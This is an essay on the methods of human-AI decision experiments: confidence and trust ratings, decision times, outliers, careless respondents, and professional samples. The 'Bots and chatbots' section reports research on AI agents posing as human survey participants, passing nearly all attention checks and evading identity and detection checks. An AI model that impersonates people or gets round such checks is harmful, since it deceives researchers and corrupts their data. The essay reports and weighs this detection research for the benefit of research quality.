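A single confidence rating at the end of a session can show only whether confident people do better than hesitant ones. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had each participant make 40 predictions and then answer "How confident were you in your decisions?" on a five-point scale from "Not at all" to "Extremely". In one experiment, 1,156 people estimated the risk that defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. In another, 732 people estimated the risk that borrowers would default.

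Participants gave each risk as a percentage, and their bonus depended on a formula called the Brier score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 30% for a borrower who repaid the loan scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, while a prediction of 50% scores 0.75. On average, people earn most by stating their honest estimate.

More confident people did not score significantly higher in any of the ten groups with an AI. They scored lower in two of the loan groups (p = .03 and .047), but two results so close to the threshold are weak evidence among ten tests. The lack of a positive relationship is more convincing, although luck must have partly hidden any real one, because nobody can predict the outcomes of 40 defendants or borrowers very well. The confidence question is also ambiguous. A participant who answered 50% whenever she was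 unsure had already expressed her doubts, so she could reasonably be confident that her percentages were sensible.

In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 participants solved six logic problems, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four of them. Afterwards they estimated how many of their final answers were correct, which can be checked against their actual scores.

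| | Underestimated their score | Estimated correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 53% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on the AI. This is plausible, but the table exaggerates it because people's actual scores help determine which column they are in. If everyone had the same 57% chance of solving each problem and guessed that they had solved three, those who solved two or fewer would count as overestimating, with an average accuracy of 29%, and those who solved four or more would count as underestimating, with an average of 74%. The reliance figures have a similar problem, because following an AI that is right two thirds of the time tends to raise people's scores, which makes them less likely to have overestimated themselves.

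Before a second set of six problems, some participants completed a tutorial that corrected their mistakes. Among them, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% for those who had underestimated their first score, and rose from 46% to 51% for those who had overestimated it. He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. But luck may also explain these changes, because unusually high and low scores tend to move back towards the average even without a tutorial.

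People can also misjudge their own scores as a group. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 LSAT problems with ChatGPT. On average, they got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study without AI, but overestimated their score by four. A second study with 452 people, which offered payment for accurate self-assessment and included its own group without AI, replicated the results.

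Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that such knowledge may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Participants also rated their confidence after each problem on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain". An estimate of 17 correct answers has only one meaning, but a mark at 80 on this slider is not a probability, just as a 6 on a seven-point item is not.

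### Confidence that moves towards the AI's

Many AI systems display their confidence, which can change how sure their users feel. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people each judged whether 120 individuals earned more than $50,000. They worked alone on the first 40 cases, with an AI on the next 40, and alone again on the last 40. When working with the AI, they answered each case themselves before seeing its prediction and confidence. They reported their own confidence on a slider from 51% to 100%, so these ratings are probabilities.

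The AI was right on 80% of the cases in the middle block and had an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help. Their average confidence moved closer to the AI's during the middle block and stayed closer in the last block, without the AI, but their accuracy did not change. Most of them were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse. The effect was weaker among people who learned the correct answer after each case.

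No group worked through all three blocks without an AI, so practice might also have raised people's confidence. Li and colleagues reply that some participants who had been more confident than the AI became less confident. But unusually high averages tend to fall when measured again anyway, so this is weaker evidence against a practice effect than it seems.

Li and colleagues also report that, across people, confidence correlated with accuracy at .17 in the first block but only .06 and .03 in the other two. They conclude that the AI disrupted the relationship, but with 270 people, differences of this size could be due to chance.

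The AI's influence was strongest on final answers. Among the 90 people who could revise their answers, average confidence differed from the AI's average by 7.9 percentage points for the first answer and only 3.0 for the final answer. A researcher who collects only the final rating may therefore be partly recording the AI's confidence, which the participant has just read on the screen.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, consider self-confidence too unreliable for deciding when people should overrule an AI. They estimated each person's chance of being right without asking for a rating. They inferred the rules the person seemed to use, let the person correct them, and checked how well the rules performed on similar cases. In an experiment with 293 people, guiding participants with these estimates led to more appropriate trust than showing only the AI's confidence, especially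 when the AI was wrong.

### What a longer decision can mean

Decision time is harder to interpret than a rating, though it looks more objective. A participant may take 30 seconds because the case is difficult, the text is long, she is checking the explanation against the evidence, or she was interrupted. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a warning from one study that completion time does not measure performance, though it may reflect engagement or effort.

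Another study in that review asked participants whether they felt the AI had sped up or slowed down their work. Such impressions are a poor substitute for measuring the time taken. According to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. Participants also predicted that they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but they used it for 47%.

Slower decisions can be more or less accurate, depending on the comparison. In the income task of Alufaisan and colleagues, people who took longer on average were more accurate, by about one percentage point per additional second. There was no such relationship in the task about defendants.

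Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared single decisions in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found the opposite. They analysed 283 people's judgements in the two-step version of the student dropout task from their study of trust and reliance, probably including some of the same participants. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds.

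The two results are compatible. Suppose a quick participant takes four seconds on easy cases and eight on hard ones, while a careful participant takes eight and sixteen. Both are slower and less accurate on the hard cases, but the careful participant can still be more accurate overall. Time and accuracy would then be positively correlated across participants because some take more care, but negatively correlated across each participant's decisions because some cases are harder.

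Spillner and colleagues also compared three ways of presenting the same explanation. People took 1.9 times as long over the second decision with the relevant data highlighted as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. Much of this difference is probably reading time. But people also took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. Reading time alone is unlikely to explain that, unless people read less of an explanation when it supports what they already think.

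### Where the timer starts

Whether an explanation seems to slow people down can depend on when the timer starts. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them. A quarter of the words each appeared after a quarter-second delay and the rest appeared without delay, so a 100-word text would take about six seconds to appear. The timer started and the answer buttons appeared only when the text was complete. For people who saw no explanation, the timer started as soon as the prediction appeared.

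A participant might decide 12 seconds after seeing a prediction without an explanation. With a 100-word explanation, she might decide 17 seconds after seeing the prediction, but the text takes the first 6 seconds to appear.

| Timer starts when | Prediction alone | With explanation | Apparent effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prediction appears | 12 s | 17 s | 5 s slower |
| the full text has appeared | 12 s | 11 s | 1 s faster |

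The first method measures the total time the explanation adds, which an employer would want to know. The second comes closer to measuring the time people spend deciding, but does not isolate it. People read about four words a second, and these texts appeared at about 16 words a second, so a thorough reader would have had about three quarters of a 100-word text left when the timer started. People with explanations could also study the case while they waited, whereas the timer was already running for people without explanations.

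Comparing the three styles of explanation with one another is fairer, because the timer followed the same rule for each and the texts were of similar length. People responded much more slowly after the extremely persuasive explanations, but were no more accurate. They may have been weighing the arguments, or wondering why the AI was so insistent. Response times varied widely, and Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs replication.

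### Skewed times and outliers

Decision times cannot be less than zero but can run to several minutes, so a few long ones can raise the mean well above the median. For example, five decisions that take 3, 4, 6, 7 and 100 seconds have a median of 6 seconds and a mean of 24. In the data of Spillner and colleagues, the mean time for the second decision was 13.2 seconds and the median was 5.9.

Researchers often analyse the logarithms of the times instead. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 5 to 10 seconds is as large as the step from 50 to 100, so a pause of several minutes has less influence. Effects then become ratios, which is why Spillner and colleagues report that texts took 4.0 times as long, rather than a number of seconds longer.

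Another remedy is to exclude very long times. Marusich and colleagues dropped every decision that took more than three standard deviations longer than that participant's own mean, which removed 145 of 6,400 decisions. Using each person's own mean avoids excluding people who are consistently slow. But very long times also raise the participant's mean and standard deviation, so the rule can miss them. If a participant makes 18 decisions in five seconds each and takes ten minutes over each of two others, the rule keeps both long times because they are only 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. With ten or fewer decisions per person, the rule could never exclude anything, because no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean.

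A rule that uses the median avoids this problem, but no rule can distinguish an interruption from careful thought, so excluding long times may remove the decisions in which people checked the explanation. Marusich and colleagues dropped each excluded decision entirely, including its accuracy and confidence rating. This hardly matters with 2.3% of decisions, but researchers who exclude more should report whether their results change when they keep everything.

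### Helpfulness ratings of an unread text

Spillner and colleagues had assumed that participants would read the explanations. To check, they hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction. In 45% of cases, participants also made their second decision in under five seconds, enough time to read about 20 words. The 45% seems to include people who had no explanation to read.

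The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer and nobody needed an explanation. Some participants may have read the instruction and thought it was a mistake by the AI. Others probably read only as much as they thought they needed. They were not simply inattentive, since their quick decisions were as accurate as their slow ones and the AI's suggestions raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%.

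Even so, the form of the explanation affected what some of them did. Among people without AI experience who saw the text version, 77% switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73% switched when they were right and the AI was wrong. Among people with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The text explanations thus seem to have persuaded the inexperienced group almost regardless of whether the AI was right.

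Suppose one of these participants strongly agrees that "The explanation helped me decide". If she noticed one useful grade in the text and skipped the rest, her answer accurately describes part of the explanation. If she noticed only that an explanation was there, she is rating its presence, much like the people who gave high ratings to placebic texts. She may also be thinking of the many cases where the AI agreed with her and the explanation therefore had little to add.

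People may not know what they based their decisions on. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, 200 participants saw an AI's predictions. Only 16 described the AI as the main basis for their decisions, 39 mentioned using it together with the data, and 80 cited the data but not the AI. Yet people who mentioned the AI were about as accurate as those who did not, and accuracy in both groups shown AI predictions depended strongly on how often the AI was right.

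More specific questions may help. In a study by He and colleagues, participants rated how helpful the explanation, "the highlighted words/phrases", had been in making their final decision, on a five-point scale from "not helpful" to "very helpful". About 57% chose "slightly" or "very slightly" helpful, and 28% gave a higher rating. These modest ratings are consistent with the behavioural results, in which the highlights had no measurable effect on accuracy or reliance. Researchers could go further by asking for the rating immediately after the AI contradicted the participant, and then asking a question that only someone who had read the explanation could answer.

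Recording where people look does not show whether an explanation affects their decisions or confidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, explanations drew participants' gaze, and four participants linked them to higher trust and more willingness to act on the AI's advice. But participants did not accept significantly more of its suggestions, and their confidence in their decisions did not change significantly.

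## Who answers: crowdsourced samples and professionals

Many participants in the experiments described so far were crowdworkers with little reason to care whether the AI was right. If enough of them ticked ratings without reading, the weak link between ratings and behaviour could be a fault of paid online studies rather than of the ratings. Pilots, doctors and security specialists know their subject and have more reason to care about it, so their ratings might match their behaviour more closely. The few studies of such people found a similarly weak link, although most are too small to be conclusive.

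### How careless answers change correlations

Careless respondents answer items without reading or thinking about them. Some pick points at random, and others straight-line, ticking the same point for every item. According to *A novel CFA+EFA model to detect aberrant respondents* (2023), random answers usually weaken the correlations between items, while straight-lining strengthens them.

Suppose careful participants rate both trust and helpfulness at 5 out of 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Careless participants use all seven points equally often, so their ratings average 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Some of them answer at random, choosing each rating independently, and others are straight-liners, who give both items the same rating. The table shows how the two ratings would correlate in the whole sample.

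| Sample | If careful ratings correlate at .40 | If careful ratings are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone careful | .40 | .00 |
| 10% answer at random | .32 | .06 |
| 10% straight-line | .61 | .35 |
| 10% do each | .50 | .32 |

The two kinds of carelessness do not cancel out. If 10% of respondents were careless in each way, a researcher would report a correlation of .32 between two unrelated attitudes.

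Random answers can also create a correlation, because they pull both of a person's ratings towards the midpoint. Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015) described this effect in *Insufficient effort responding*. It grows as the careful answers move away from the midpoint. If careful participants averaged 6 instead of 5, the random answers in the second row would turn a true correlation of 0 into .22 and raise one of .40 to .43. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* calls the overall effect on correlations unpredictable.

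Careless responding can also create a correlation between a rating and behaviour. Suppose careful participants agree with the AI on 75% of 20 decisions, give or take 12 percentage points, and their agreement is unrelated to their trust. Another tenth of the sample clicks at random, which produces about 50% agreement and lower trust ratings on average. Across the whole sample, trust and agreement will then correlate at about .14, close to the average of .15 in Patton's review. If the careless tenth accepted every suggestion but still rated trust at random, the correlation would be about −.14.

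Carelessness probably did not produce the correlation of .25 that Spillner and colleagues found, because their participants' average trust was close to the midpoint of the scale. Studies with high average ratings are more vulnerable. Carelessness can affect correlations with accuracy as well as with agreement. *Insufficient Effort Responding as a Potential Confound* found, in data from 243 people, that careless respondents did worse on tests, which can inflate the correlation between test scores and ratings.

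Inattentive answers affect comparisons between groups more predictably, because they tend to shrink the difference. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, notes that inattentive people would pull a favourable average down towards the midpoint. If one explanation earns an average trust rating of 5.0 from careful participants and another earns 5.5, the difference is 0.50 standard deviations. With 10% random answers in each group, it falls to about 0.37, and a researcher needs about 113 people per group instead of 64 to detect it.

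SIOP also warns that careless answers can distort factor analysis, especially when a scale mixes favourable and unfavourable statements. Such answers may therefore explain part of the distrust factor that Scharowski and colleagues found.

Single items make carelessness hard to spot, because there is no second answer on the same question to check for consistency. Identical ratings of trust, confidence and helpfulness are only weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose 40% of careful participants mark 7 on each item, 30% mark 6, 20% mark 5 and 10% mark 4. Even if the three ratings were unrelated, 10% of careful participants would give three identical ratings. If a tenth of the sample carelessly straight-lined, nearly half of the people with identical ratings would be careful participants, and the share would be higher if the ratings were related. *Valid vs. Invalid straightlining* makes the general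 point that better questions can increase the number of identical answers, so a researcher who excludes everyone with such answers may remove good respondents.

### Bots and chatbots

Researchers recruit many crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, or through Prolific, which specialises in research. Both platforms forbid participants from using AI, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. But Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that an AI agent could complete surveys on its own and pass 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks.

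Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent would need more than the ability to complete a survey to threaten a managed panel. It would also need an account with a believable history, and would have to evade identity and device checks across many studies. They distinguish such agents from people who ask a chatbot for help with some of the answers. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful because the published estimates count different things.

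*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* and *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* looked for AI agents among survey respondents. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared participants' keystrokes with the text they submitted, to find answers they could not have typed themselves. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked participants whether they had used AI.

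| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms | apparent agents | 11–16% on MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | seven platforms | people failing tests for AI | 6–41%, depending on the platform |
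| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | 928 people on Prolific in 2025 | text from AI or another outside source | about 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | people on one popular platform | admitted use of language models for written answers | 34% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Of the people who took the second row's tests in person, 2.4% also failed, but subtracting these false positives still leaves about 4% to 40%. Some of the remainder may be careless humans, since crowdworkers in a hurry may fail such tests more often than people in a room with a researcher.

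Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a problem with the low figures in the first row, since Prolific funded the study and built the tool that detected the agents. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who are probably more honest than average. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, points out that outside researchers can't verify the results because they have no access to the tool. In a trial, the tool recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. With so few human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.4%, so the 1% or less flagged on most platforms may all be human. The trial also provides little evidence about agents built to evade the tool.

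The flagged answers on MTurk were poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers tested on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. The flagged answers therefore probably came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades, rather than from chatbots. Some may have come from people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes finding that apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and wanted the money.

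The Prolific-funded study found that differences in quality between human samples mattered several times more than agents did. Panels that recruit and manage their own participants gave the best data, and open marketplaces gave the worst. This conclusion favors Prolific, which runs a panel of the first kind, but it is plausible because such a panel can remove people who answer badly. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) gives worse estimates for the wider market research industry, with fraud at 15–30%, and up to 45% on some platforms.

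Chatbots are less of a problem for ratings than for written answers, because choosing a rating is quicker than asking a chatbot for one. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* identifies the highest risk in tasks with a lot of text. These include some of the decision tasks in explanation studies, such as law school admission questions. A participant who pastes these questions into a chatbot has a second AI adviser that the researcher doesn't know about. She will probably reject the study's wrong advice and accept its right advice, and this will look like her own good judgement.

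In the keystroke study, participants who had outsourced their text scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others but answered questionnaire scales less consistently. Simulations suggested that keeping these participants in the sample could shrink an effect by 10% and raise the required sample size by up to 30%. That is not enough to explain the gap between ratings and behaviour, and the food and apartment experiments found such gaps before ChatGPT existed.

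### What attention checks repair

An attention check, such as "Please select 'disagree' here", shows whether a person is reading. Excluding people who fail removes some random answers and straight-lining, but not errors from a tendency to agree with statements or from misreading an item, since attentive people make these errors too.

A person can pass a check and still skip the explanation, as the hidden instruction in Spillner and colleagues' study suggests. Attention may also fade later. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* cites a small study in which people coped with months of repeated questions by answering faster, and their answers became more neutral. If something similar happens when participants rate their trust after every decision, a drift towards the midpoint could be mistaken for a change in trust.

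Excluding people who fail a check can create a difference between groups that did not exist. Suppose each of two groups has 80 patient people, who rate their trust at 5, and 20 impatient people, who rate it at 4. One group reads a long explanation, and all 20 impatient people fail a check at the end. The other group reads a short one, and only ten of the impatient people fail. After the exclusions, average trust is 5.00 with the long explanation and 4.89 with the short one, although neither explanation affected trust. Researchers can avoid this by running the check before random assignment. If the check has to come later, they can report the results with and without the excluded people.

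Researchers need to screen both the task and the questionnaire. A participant may make the decisions carefully because a bonus depends on them, then rush through the ratings because her answers there don't affect her pay.

To guard against AI-generated answers, researchers can log keystrokes and choose platforms that verify identities. In *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), Prolific reports that its tool was 100% accurate in internal tests. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* cautions that nobody has independently tested such countermeasures against people trying to defeat them, and recommends that researchers check how much their results would change if some of the answers came from AI.

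### Low stakes

Even an attentive crowdworker may have little to report about trust, because someone who is paid the same for any answer is not vulnerable to the AI's mistakes and has to imagine depending on it.

Payment per task also gives a crowd worker a reason to hurry. If a study pays $3 for 20 decisions, someone who spends 30 seconds on each earns $18 an hour, and someone who spends 15 seconds earns $36. Accepting the AI's answers without checking them is then a sensible way to earn money, whatever the worker thinks of the AI, so she may give it a low trust rating and still agree with it every time.

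Small bonuses do not change this much. Suppose each correct answer earns an extra 10 cents, and checking the explanation takes 20 seconds and raises the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points. Checking then earns the worker 1.5 cents on average, or $2.70 an hour. To match the $18 that the slower worker earns anyway, the bonus would have to be about 67 cents per correct answer. Many people will still check because they want to be right.

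Short sessions also limit trust because a participant who has used an AI for 15 minutes can report little more than a first impression, whereas a colleague earns trust over months, partly by how she handles her mistakes. Experience from earlier studies may matter as much as session length. Regular participants may have used many simulated AIs that researchers had set up to make mistakes, and may have learned to expect some. Their ratings would then partly reflect their view of AIs in experiments, which are wrong far more often than a company would accept in a product.

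### The case for online samples

These problems are less worrying because the gap between ratings and behaviour remained in the mushroom study, where participants lost points for wrong decisions, and when Buçinca and colleagues repeated their online experiments. People also still overestimated their scores when Fernandes and colleagues paid them for accuracy.

Crowdworkers also pay more attention to explanations than the pessimistic view suggests. Participants in a study by Nourani and colleagues thought less of a system whose explanations made little sense, so they must have looked at the explanations.

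The strongest argument for online samples is that they can be large. A study needs about 123 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .25 between trust and reliance. Crowdsourcing can supply them in a day, while few researchers can recruit that many radiologists. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study of AI agents, told Retraction Watch that returning to in-person interviews would be "extremely regressive", partly because those samples are usually less diverse. Prolific sells online samples, but his point about diversity is fair.

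However, a larger sample reduces only random error. The spurious correlation of .14 in the earlier example would usually not be significant in a sample of 50 but almost always would be in a sample of 1,000. Removing careless respondents is therefore more important in a large sample.

### Army aviators

Ranes and colleagues avoided many of these problems by testing 17 active-duty US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, the aviators handled four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could hand any of these to automation, on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. After every trial, the aviators filled in the 12-item questionnaire by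 Jian and colleagues, rating each item on a seven-point scale.

Trust scores did not significantly predict how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves (p = .99) or whether they followed a prompt (p = .39). The task mattered much more. Each task offered 68 opportunities to delegate, one per aviator per trial.

| Task | Trials in which the aviator delegated it |
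|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| System monitoring | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Aviators also followed prompts more often when they felt busier. They scored about one point higher on performance for every additional 10% of the time they used automation.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that a gap exists between belief and behaviour, and that questionnaires alone cannot predict how aviators will use automation. The practical advice is sound, but the study can't show that belief and behaviour are unrelated. With 17 people, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −.48 to .48, which includes nearly every correlation found among crowdworkers. The study could reliably detect only a correlation of about .63 or more. Running four trials per person helps a little, but not as much as testing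 68 aviators would.

The questionnaire was also at a disadvantage because it produced one score for the automation as a whole. An aviator who trusted the automation to track a target but not to answer the radio could not report that difference, and no overall score could have predicted the pattern in the table. The stakes were also not much higher than for a crowdworker, since a mistake in a desktop simulation cannot cause a real crash.

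### Security specialists and breast cancer clinicians

Experiments that vary the explanation need fewer people to detect a large effect than a small one. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) had 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity work with an AI on blocking malicious internet domains. Those who saw explanations reported lower trust than those who did not. Explanations neither made the task feel more demanding nor improved performance.

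Placebic explanations had the opposite effect, with almost any text raising trust. Roch and colleagues suggest that people who know the subject have their own criteria for a suspicious domain, and that seeing what the AI counts as suspicious can make them doubt it. If so, the lower ratings reflect what the explanations said, as a good rating should. But the doubts didn't help participants make better decisions.

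If half the participants saw explanations, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a performance difference of about 0.48 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed the average gain of 0.09 in Haag's meta-analysis. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) did find that the style of explanation affected security analysts' accuracy and how well they calibrated their trust, but it also used simulated tasks and had a relatively small sample.

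Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, recorded trust, time and accuracy. Their 28 participants, mostly radiologists, classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without the AI and then ten at each of four stages with it. The AI showed only its diagnosis in the first stage, then added probabilities in the second, the tumour's location in the third, and areas of high and low confidence within that location in the fourth. For each image, participants answered "How much do you trust the AI suggestion?" on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely".

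| Change from diagnosis only | Probabilities | Plus location | Plus areas of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | −0.05 | +0.06 | −0.15 |
| Accuracy (percentage points) | +0.5 | −7.3* | −6.8* |
| Decision time | no significant change | no significant change | longer* |

An asterisk marks a significant change. With the diagnosis alone, average trust was 3.03 and accuracy was 74%. Adding the location lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about seven percentage points but left trust almost unchanged, so a designer who looked only at the ratings would have seen no reason to remove the location.

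This result is weaker because everyone went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could also have lowered accuracy and slowed decisions. Varying the order would separate these possible causes, even with 28 people.

Trust correlated with agreement at .85, but this does not contradict the gap between clinicians' trust and behaviour, because agreement was also a rating. Participants answered "How much do you agree with the AI suggestion?" on a second five-point slider next to the one for trust, and answers to two such similar questions about the same image would be expected to correlate highly. The accuracy figures also depend partly on this slider, because the researchers counted any rating above the midpoint as acceptance of the AI's diagnosis and asked for a separate diagnosis only when the rating was below it.

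Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) compared images on which the AI showed high or low confidence in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a second paper on what appear to be the same 28 clinicians. High confidence raised trust and led clinicians to rely on the AI too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low confidence reduced trust and agreement, and decisions took longer. Ratings and decisions changed together from image to image, as they did in studies that changed the quality of automation. Part of the extra time may be due to the images themselves, since an AI tends to be unsure about difficult images, which take longer anyway.

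The clinicians received $80 each, far more than most crowdworkers, but they were not treating patients during the study and had only a short time with an unfamiliar system. About 65% had already used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, and all had volunteered for a study about it, so their trust may not be typical of their profession.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists reported more trust in the AI and more confidence in their diagnoses with explanations than with a conventional AI. The explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy, according to a later dermatology study. Across these three cases, professionals' trust with explanations fell in one, stayed the same in another and rose in the third, without a matching gain in accuracy in any of them.

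### Physicians and the public

That later study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is the largest of the clinical ones, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and reached a wider audience through articles such as Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The article reports the main figures correctly but wrongly describes some explanations as "intentionally low quality". The study used the AI systems' explanations without selecting among them, and three dermatologists graded their quality.

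The members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that was right on ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the relevant areas, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

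| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, people still improved the most with written explanations, gaining 7.7 points compared with 4.8 with the prediction alone. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, written explanations would be better than the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Xu and colleagues write that people "trusted" these explanations more, but they infer this from accuracy, not from a trust rating.

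The physicians had the much harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and the AI's help raised this by about 21 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly affected them, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

The physicians may have had little accuracy to lose. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 points, while the public started at about 70%. The same problem affects the study's count of "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI would still have about a three in four chance of missing every case with wrong advice, and would often count as deferential. The comparison with 320 medical students is fairer because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, whether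 it was right or wrong, so expertise probably offers some protection.

Written explanations raised physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points and the prediction alone raised it by 25.8, but this difference was not significant. Written explanations made physicians slightly more confident. They also seem to have made that confidence a better guide to accuracy, since the two correlated at .49 with written explanations and at only .08 without the AI. Among the public, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

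If this result holds up, confidence ratings given after reading an explanation would be more informative from physicians than from patients. But the 153 physicians were divided among four kinds of AI output, with about 38 in each group, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of .49 is wide, from roughly .2 to .7.
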